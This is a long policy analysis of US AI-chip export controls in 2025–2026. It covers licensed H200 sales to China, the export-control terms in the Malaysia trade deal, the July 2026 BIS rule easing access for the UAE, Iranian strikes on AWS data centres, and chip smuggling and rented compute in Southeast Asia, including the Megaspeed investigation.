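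Few of these chips arrived at first. The records, dated 11 May, list the sales as approved but not shipped. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. BIS kept approving buyers that month, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, Forkast reported. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped, AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not say why or for how long.

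Those sales made up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The tariff on them would have raised about $600 million if Nvidia declared import values equal to its selling prices.

Beijing was the main obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because China would not approve large imports, according to people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run the models on Chinese chips.

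The Hong Kong estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost only $4,000, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

Scarcity pushed up prices inside China. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier and roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Smuggling therefore remained profitable despite the policy change in Washington, because Beijing's import limits kept legal supply low.

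Congress has tried to take back some control. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block particular chip licences. The Senate Armed Services Committee later added it to its version of the annual defence bill, Forkast reported.

### Export controls in tariff deals

In 2025 the administration also began asking for export-control promises in return for lower tariffs. An early example is the EU's joint statement with the United States that August. The EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place. Seven months earlier, the AI Diffusion Rule had exempted only ten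 of the EU's 27 members from its limits.

Malaysia promised much more in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States kept a 19 percent tariff on most Malaysian goods but removed it from a long list of products. In return, the agreement commits Malaysia to align with all unilateral American export controls and to make sure its companies do not fill the gap when American companies stop selling to someone. Malaysia must also cooperate in limiting its citizens' dealings with organisations on the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list.

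Under another article, if Washington restricts imports from other countries for security reasons, Malaysia would have to take a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. The Malaysian government stressed that this applied only to concerns both countries shared, but critics at home saw it as handing part of Malaysia's trade policy to Washington.

Shreya's server shipments from India to Russia had shown that a third country's customs officers enforce only their own country's law, and these clauses address that weakness. If Malaysia aligned its law with American controls, its officers could stop a shipment at the port. This matters because Malaysia appears to have been a large smuggling route to China. But Malaysia would first have to write the promise into its regulations and pay for the inspectors.

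### What the courts took away

Malaysia's 19 percent rate rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate trade in a national emergency. Two lower courts had already ruled against Trump's use of the law when Malaysia signed, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs.

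The ruling removed the penalty that the agreement was meant to reduce. Malaysia had not yet brought the agreement into force and now had a good reason to wait. Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a general surcharge under the Trade Act of 1974, which limits the rate to 15 percent and the duration to 150 days unless Congress extends it. He could no longer threaten a single country with a sudden, very high tariff over its export policy.

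The semiconductor tariff survived because it rests on a different law, Section 232. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative announced new tariffs aimed at industrial overcapacity but excluded chips because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안 (2026) in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. The broad chip tariff that Lutnick has promised would therefore be the strongest remaining tariff threat against countries such as Malaysia, which packages and tests chips for much of the world.

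Taiwan negotiated a partial exemption from Section 232 duties in a deal announced on 15 January 2026. Taiwanese companies building chip plants in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the plants' planned capacity free of those duties during construction.

Malaysia's later conduct suggests that its October promises did little to bind it. By September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a state project, although BIS had warned that using them could break American rules. The court ruling may not have influenced this, but if the agreement had been working, Malaysia would have risked its tariff terms as well as its supply of Nvidia chips.

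### The AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The administration also offered help to buyers who chose American technology. On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for a particular country or region. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies can seek loans, guarantees and diplomatic support from federal agencies, but they still need export licences.

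Saudi Arabia and the UAE hardly need American loans, so the programme should matter more to countries that Huawei can tempt with a cheap, complete system. The State Department took a similar approach when it tried to outbid Huawei in Egypt.

Pax Silica is a group of governments that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and compute. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who later praised G42's tracking system, leads it. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026, and India in February. Saudi Arabia was not among these early members.

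The Pax Silica declaration is a political statement, and signing it does not entitle a country to chips. The UAE remained in Country Group D:4 for another six months. Membership lets a Gulf government show publicly which side it is on, and gives Washington a forum in which to ask for tighter controls. Pax Silica resembles the coalition against Russia more in its membership than in its rules, because the United States does not exempt Pax Silica members from its licensing in return for adopting similar controls.

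### The draft that tied chips to investment

In early March 2026 Bloomberg and Reuters reported on a draft BIS rule that would have set terms for chip buyers worldwide. Orders of up to about 1,000 GB300s would have faced a simple review. For the largest orders, of around 200,000 or more, the buyer's government would have had to give security promises and invest in American AI infrastructure. The UAE had already promised to match its own data centres with American ones, and the draft would have made that kind of promise a general rule.

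The thresholds were high by earlier standards. A thousand GB300s have a combined TPP of 60 million, which is more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders and equals about 3,800 H100s. Two hundred thousand GB300s equal about 760,000 H100s. In November 2025, G42 and Humain each received approval for less than a fifth of that amount, so neither would have triggered the investment requirement.

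If Washington had published a price, buyers would have known what it wanted, which Gulf governments had previously learned only in private talks. A published price would also have favoured rich countries. Saudi Arabia could finance a data centre in Texas to get chips for one in Riyadh, but India or Brazil would have found it much harder to spend public money that way. American companies would have had to tell their largest foreign customers to pay twice.

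The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from interagency review on 13 March 2026, about a week after the reports, without giving a public reason. It had already denied wanting to bring back the AI Diffusion Rule and had pointed to its Gulf agreements as the model. American officials could still ask for investment in each negotiation, but no fixed amount guaranteed a buyer its chips.

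## The war with Iran and easier access for the UAE, February to July 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign that Washington called Operation Epic Fury. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at neighbours that host American forces. Iranian drones had damaged three data centres in the Gulf by 13 March, when the Commerce Department withdrew its draft. Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its export rules for the UAE, citing the country's help in the war as one reason.

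### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Early the next day, 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted the company, and that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the drone strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

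AWS at first said only that "objects" had started a fire and that the authorities had cut the power. It expected repairs to take at least a day. It later reported structural damage and warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Its services in the region were still disrupted more than six months later, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

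AWS divides its UAE operation into three "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power supplies. Customers who keep copies of their data in two zones can carry on working if a fire or power cut disables one. The drones took two of the three zones offline at once, so many customers who had paid for this backup still lost service. The outages affected banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The US military also uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected that system.

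Iran also reportedly struck Jebel Ali, Dubai's main port, on 1 March, according to a photo caption in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Servers can arrive by air, so a damaged port is a bigger problem for heavy equipment such as transformers and generators. The effect on insurance is harder to judge, because the premium in the Carnegie Endowment's war model was assumed, not taken from what insurers have charged.

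### The Abu Dhabi campus

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a possible target and included a map of the site. Two people told Reuters that the location was correct and that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

State-backed Emirati companies kept building after taking steps to protect their workers, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, and Humain said its projects in Saudi Arabia were on schedule. On 8 December 2026 G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according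 to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

Engineers still had to commission the two Abu Dhabi buildings, testing the power, cooling and equipment before normal use. That left little time to meet OpenAI's forecast that the first 200 megawatts would start running in 2026. Even so, the war does not seem to have delayed this part of the project much.

The war may change the other 4 gigawatts far more. In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan for a single campus of 10 square miles. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah for the most sensitive data, including military data. The new design also includes interceptors and jamming equipment to defend against drones and missiles. G42 said that work was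 going as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

A scattered campus would be harder to destroy, but each site would need its own power connection, cooling and guards. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. Customers can easily run finished models at many separate sites, but they usually prefer to train a large model in one place. A smaller site could still be big enough for training. By Mohammed Soliman's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, a 200-megawatt site would hold about 100,000.

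### What the July rule changed

The new BIS rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026. It removes the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) and adds it to A:5, the group for close partners.

Much of the benefit is unrelated to AI. For example, an American company can now use a standing exception to show a drone subject to missile controls at an Abu Dhabi trade fair. Americans may also give more help to the UAE's own drone programmes. BIS kept the licence requirements for such goods but made more exceptions available.

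Advanced AI chips needed separate treatment because BIS did not enforce its country-based licence requirement for the most powerful chips in A:5 countries. Moving the UAE into that group would have freed nearly every Emirati buyer from the requirement.

BIS prevented this in two ways. For the most powerful chips, it said it would keep enforcing in the UAE the worldwide requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had left in the regulations. BIS had promised 14 months earlier to rescind that rule. For the weaker data-centre chips in paragraph "b" of 3A090, it rewrote the requirement to name the UAE.

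A sale is exempt from the requirement only if the ultimate consignee (the organisation that finally receives the chips) and all the end users are on a new list called Supplement No. 8. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that BIS wrote this exemption into the requirement for the weaker chips but did not amend the one for the most powerful chips, where the exemption depends on the list itself and the rule's introduction.

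The table shows the status of different buyers under the July rule. Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is an exception that covers certain military items, satellites and other sensitive goods. A data-centre company might use it to import thermal cameras for its guards.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | STA? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
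| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company | No, but BIS promises a favourable review | No | Not applicable |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all other buyers | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

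### Why "licence-free" is misleading

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the rule widens the UAE's access to licence exceptions, many of which depend on BIS approving the recipient by name. Press coverage often wrongly described chips and military goods as now licence-free for the UAE. The firm writes that a company missing from the list of approved recipients "gains nothing from the reclassification". This is right about AI chips but slightly overstated in general, since some of the wider exceptions do not depend on the list.

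Some reporters did mention the condition. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, wrote that the government and "approved companies" would not need licences. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, wrote that G42 would be able to buy the most advanced processors without limits, but would have to become American within nine months. The rule does not cap how many chips a company on the list can receive. This was a large concession to G42, whose November 2025 licence had covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s.

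BIS expected the change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year across all kinds of goods. That number is a poor measure of the change's importance for AI, because one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Amazon, G42 and a start-up

Suppose Amazon orders 10,000 GB300s to replace equipment in the UAE. The seller first confirms that an Amazon subsidiary will receive the chips and that no unlisted company will be an end user. It must then make the usual checks for prohibited buyers and uses, because those controls still apply to listed companies. If it finds no problem, it can ship the chips without applying to BIS.

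Amazon will rent the chips to banks, shops and other companies that are not on the list. These customers probably do not count as end users, because BIS has distinguished the company that takes possession of a chip from customers who only rent time on it. If every customer had to be on the list, the exemption would be almost useless to a cloud company. But Amazon would need a licence to sell some of the servers to a bank in Dubai, or to move them to Riyadh, since Saudi Arabia had no such list and was still in D:4.

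In July 2026 the new rule let G42 buy chips on the same terms as American companies in the UAE, but only for 270 days. In October 2025 Washington had licensed exports to those companies while G42 was still waiting, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The rule put G42 on the same list as them but gave an expiry date only to G42 and Core42.

Under the list, both approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's introduction, the two companies must apply to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. Even if G42 becomes a U.S. company, it might therefore still need BIS to issue a notice before the deadline. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the expiry date as 10 April, but the date in the rule is 6 April.

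BIS did not define "U.S. company", as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes. If registration in the United States were enough, G42 could comply with little more than paperwork. A test like the headquarters test for Chinese companies would require a real change of ownership. One of the eight American companies could also buy control of G42. Microsoft already owns part of it, and if Microsoft took a majority, G42 could perhaps claim its place on the list as a Microsoft subsidiary, with no expiry date.

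In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. They were also considering a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. American ownership would give G42 a better claim to remain on the list but no guarantee, because BIS can rewrite the list at any time and issued the July rule without asking for public comment. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that American ownership would turn a licence into "a property right".

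If the approval lapses, the rule does not require G42 to give up chips it already has, so G42 has a reason to take delivery of as many as it can before April.

The third buyer is an Emirati start-up with no Chinese owners that wants eight servers full of GB300s. It is not on the list, so the seller needs a licence. An Indian start-up would not have needed one for the same servers in July, unless its owners or plans raised a problem, although India is also in A:5. The Emirati company can do one of three things:

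- ask the seller to apply for an ordinary licence
- ask BIS to add it to the list
- rent computing power from G42 or an American cloud company

A request to join the list goes to the commerce secretary, who must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. This is fast compared with earlier Gulf approvals. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) points out that the rule does not specify what the company has to submit. The rule states only that BIS will consider American security and foreign policy interests, and the applicant's ability to comply and its record. The 2024 data-centre scheme set out detailed security conditions and gave the Defense and Energy departments a part in the decision, but the July process does not mention either department.

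Renting is probably the quickest choice for a start-up. The rule therefore favours American cloud companies and G42 over smaller Emirati companies that want their own hardware. An Abu Dhabi state oil company would face the same choice, since the government's approval does not cover companies it owns.

### The promise to MGX

BIS also wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. It says this in one sentence of the introduction but not in the regulations themselves, so each sale still needs a licence. However, "involving" is broad and might cover purchases that MGX finances for another company.

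The rule gives no reason for singling out MGX. MGX, like G42, answers to Sheikh Tahnoun. In 2025 it used a digital currency issued by the Trump family's World Liberty Financial to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). BIS could have answered the suspicion of a political favour by publishing the security case for MGX, as it could for the companies on the list.

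### How good were the reasons?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it issued the rule because the UAE had played a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, had investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion, and had become a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) added that the country had reaffirmed its promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones.

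The first three explain why Washington wanted to reward the UAE, but they are little evidence that chips would be safe there. BIS did not describe what the UAE had done in the war. The war cannot be the whole explanation, because the two governments had agreed on their AI partnership in May 2025 and G42 had offered to let American officials monitor its clusters before the fighting began. It may have sped up the easing of access. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoun approached the White House directly after the war started, according to TNW.

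The UAE's trade controls are more relevant to the risk, and the evidence on them is mixed. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country and says it works closely with the local authorities. But the UAE belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate controls on arms, missile technology, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological materials. Emirati companies have also supplied electronic parts and Nvidia products to Russia since 2022. BIS praised the country as a "critical global commercial and logistics hub", but its ports and trading companies also make it useful to smugglers.

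More recent evidence is limited. In October 2025 BIS added 29 entries to the Entity List, of which 19 were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the UAE, according to International Trade Insights. These additions cannot show that the problem has shrunk, because they cover only the cases BIS chose to pursue.

The approved list deals with this risk better than the country's new status does. Small traders still need licences. The companies that can buy freely are large and easy to identify, and they have a great deal to lose. BIS evidently did not trust the UAE's controls enough to treat it like other A:5 countries. One weakness is that the list covers only final recipients and end users, so a shipment can still pass through an unlisted purchaser or freight company.

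The rule does not mention Iran's attacks on data centres. Destroying a chip hurts its owner and customers but does not help China, so BIS may have seen the attacks as a commercial risk. That risk becomes a security matter if the American government or American AI companies come to depend on computing power in the Gulf.

The rule did less to restrict who could rent the chips. It contained no reporting or monitoring duties like those that came with the licences of November 2025. Chinese-owned companies still could not receive the chips themselves, and BIS could require a licence if a supplier knew that a Chinese company would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But according to Covington's description of the controls in July, they did not generally stop a listed company from renting chips to a Chinese customer for civilian work. BIS narrowed that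 gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule on rented compute. That rule should also apply to G42 and the eight American companies, since the July list does not override controls on end use.

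## Diversion and rented compute in Southeast Asia, 2023 to November 2026

The UAE rule of July 2026 left approved companies largely free to rent chips to Chinese customers, a business already worth billions of dollars in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026, a seller could in practice ship an H100 to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand without an American licence, unless the buyer or its plans raised a problem. Chinese companies rented computing power in these countries, and smugglers sent chips through them to China.

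### Smuggling and renting

In a typical smuggling scheme, a company in an unrestricted country orders servers, says it will use them there, and sends them on to China under false papers. This breaks American law, which also covers shipments between foreign countries, as the Justice Department explains in a court filing.

If a Chinese developer rents instead, the chips stay in a Malaysian or Singaporean operator's data centre. The developer sends its data and instructions over the internet and gets back a trained model. Some developers carry the data by hand; in June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia servers.

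Renting was largely lawful because the headquarters test did not cover remote customers, although the controls on weapons and military intelligence uses still applied.

A Chinese developer can train much the same model on chips rented abroad as on chips smuggled into China. By renting, it can get the newest chips in bulk, with the manufacturer's support, but the American government can still inspect the data centre or put pressure on its owner. The government has almost no control over smuggled chips once they are in China.

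### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left some sellers unsure whether the headquarters test still covered the most powerful chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test had covered them continuously since 17 November 2023.

The AI Diffusion Rule had also made this part of the test stricter by moving it to another section of the regulations. The 2023 version applied only if the seller knew that the chip was going to a company with a Chinese parent. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the section now containing the requirement has no such condition. An honest distributor can therefore be liable even if the buyer deceived it about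 having a Chinese parent.

BIS was more lenient with data centres. "Until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" operators that otherwise followed the rules to stop using, storing or servicing chips. Hogan Lovells reads this as covering operators that may have received chips without a valid licence. This spared their customers a sudden shutdown, but it also let a Chinese-owned data centre keep using chips it should not have received. The guidance did not excuse the original sale, and it did not restrict renting.

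### Estimates of smuggled and rented compute

Researchers have to estimate smuggling from indirect evidence. In a June 2025 study for the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used reports of individual smuggling deals and other clues to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's higher estimate covers a longer period, up to the end of 2025, and measures computing power instead of counting chips.

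The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian customs records would equal about 95,000 H100s at about $34,000 per chip, the price of the H100 servers that Shreya sent to Russia. The comparison misses servers that smugglers sent through other countries or declared to Chinese customs as something else.

*Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes the internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, which give an idea of the scale of renting. One entry shows that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Another shows a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

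Both entries work out at about $3.45 million per system, a plausible price for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which Megaspeed advertises. If every system was such a rack, and each chip was as powerful as a B200, the two entries together come to:

1,055 systems × 72 chips × 36,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 ≈ 173,000 H100s

Both entries amended the same agreement, so they may overlap. The larger one alone would equal about 100,000 H100s.

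| What the figure covers | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled to China (CNAS) | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
| Compute smuggled to China (Epoch AI) | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 |
| Gap in Malaysian and Chinese customs records (Juniewicz) | 2024 and 2025 | $3.2 billion, or about 95,000 H100s |
| Alibaba's orders from Megaspeed, calculated from AsiaOne | 2024 and 2025 | 100,000 to 173,000 H100-equivalents |

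The last row counts one customer's orders from one supplier, not chips in use. Total renting was probably much larger. Reuters found that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $6.8 billion on computing abroad that year, though ByteDance disputed the report.

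The smuggling and rental figures differ mainly because smuggled chips are in China, while rented chips count towards Malaysia's or Indonesia's total. Estimates of compute in China therefore understate how much Chinese developers can use. A crackdown on smuggling could push more of them to rent.

### Prosecutions

Operation Gatekeeper, in Texas, is the largest of the American cases described here. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips and received more than $50 million from China to fund the scheme, Jasper Ward reported for Reuters. According to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025), prosecutors allege that workers at several American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels on H100s and H200s with labels for an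 invented brand, "Sandkyan".

Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported that federal agents seized more than $50 million of chips and detained two other men. The Justice Department's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* alleges that one of them discussed giving officials false information about the final customer to get seized equipment released. The two men faced maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years.

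| Case | Amount | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men in custody in December 2025 |
| California | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people arrested in August 2025 |
| Florida | 400 A100s allegedly exported | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Singapore, several cases | About $390 million in the first | Four people and four companies charged between February 2025 and July 2026 |

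Bloomberg's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) covers the California case, in which two Chinese nationals allegedly used a company in El Monte to export H100s and other chips. The complaint alleges that the company shipped goods to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia but received payments from Hong Kong and China. The Justice Department's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology* reports prosecutors' allegations that the Florida defendants worked together from September 2023 to November 2025 and used Malaysia and Thailand as transit points.

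These cases cover a small part of the trade. At $34,000 a chip, the $160 million in Texas would have bought about 4,700 H100s, less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. All three American cases also involved people or companies in the United States, where police can search warehouses and make arrests. They have far fewer chances to do either when a server goes from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia and then China. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that the government was stepping up its efforts, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

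### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed rented chips to a Chinese customer, and investigators suspect it of diverting hardware. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. On 10 November 2023, a British Virgin Islands entity belonging to Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, sold Megaspeed to its current Singaporean owner. Four days later, Nvidia certified it as an official cloud partner, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* (2026).

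The headquarters test took effect a week after Alice Huang sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a Singaporean company. The timing does not show why Huang sold, but having a Singaporean parent put Megaspeed outside the test, at least on paper. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that Swiftdata had existed only since October 2023.

It is less clear who controlled Megaspeed after the sale. The media reported that Alice Huang stopped being its managing director that November. But *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes her as its chief executive, chairperson and one of its main controllers when police later investigated it. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

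In January 2024 Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to an Alibaba unit. Alibaba paid in June, and Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia. Company filings show that Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Over 2024 and 2025 it recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware.

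Under the headquarters test, Apex could not receive the chips itself without a licence. But it could rent from Megaspeed and pay billions of dollars towards particular machines without taking possession of them, an arrangement close to buying them.

### The suspected diversion and the investigations

Diverting the chips to China would have been illegal whoever paid for them. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of its largest data centre that matched the design for a Shanghai project linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg later reported, citing filings with Chinese regulators, that Chinese companies linked to her and Megaspeed had installed smuggled Nvidia chips at the Shanghai site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The internal records Reuters saw do not show any hardware reaching China or identify who used the rented computing power.

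The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later testified that he had learned of the investigation in 2024, which would be at least five months before Nvidia stopped sales.

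Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025, over possible false declarations about server purchases. For four months, Singapore and the United States investigated the company without sharing what they knew. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the Singaporean agencies learned of the American interest only on 24 June, when BIS officers carried out a check at the company.

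The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Police asked the American server maker Supermicro for information, but it cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked US authorities for help several times and says it received little.

In February 2026 Singapore found too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. But it warned her for knowingly giving police inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and barred her from returning to Singapore. Investigations of the company and six other people continue. The US Justice Department has taken over the American criminal investigation, and by early December 2026 neither country had charged Megaspeed.

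Democrats on two House committees asked whether the Commerce Department's inquiry had been halted and whether Nvidia had contacted investigators, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). When the Justice Department commented publicly, it accused neither Nvidia nor anyone at the Commerce Department of doing anything wrong.

### The upheaval at Nvidia

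In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had determined that China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang, who had developed a relationship with Jensen Huang, to collect information on him. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026) notes that the alleged operation also sought to make Nvidia push for greater Chinese access to chips. China denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Singapore says it did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage.

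Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November. President Donald Trump publicly called for his return, and on 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him after input from the US government, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia CEO* (Moyo, 2026) reported that the board said his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia's independent investigation continues.

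No public evidence connects the relationship to Nvidia's decision to accept Megaspeed as a customer. Jensen Huang testified that he first met Alice Huang at a dinner for new customers at the end of 2023, which would have been after Nvidia certified Megaspeed. Mollman also found no public evidence that Jensen Huang had knowingly acted for China. He told Congress he had not believed she was a spy and denied giving away secrets, according to The New Indian Express' *AI and spies* (2026).

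### The blacklisting of 23 November

On the day of the reinstatement, the Commerce Department also moved to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. The department named six related companies, including Swiftdata, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, and companies in Malaysia and Thailand, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). It cited a "significant risk" of Megaspeed "being or becoming involved in" diversion, a much lower standard than a criminal court would require. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American rules.

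Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing affects other suppliers more. Megaspeed had bought equipment from Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List since 2023. Nvidia said it did not plan to sell to Aivres. The new listing should make it harder for Megaspeed to get spare parts and replacement servers, but it does not remove the chips already in its data centres.

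### What Singapore and Malaysia did

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes companies that lie to suppliers or customs officers. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that his government did not want companies to use Singapore as a "conduit" around American rules. The government was working on a mechanism that would let the United States enforce those rules itself.

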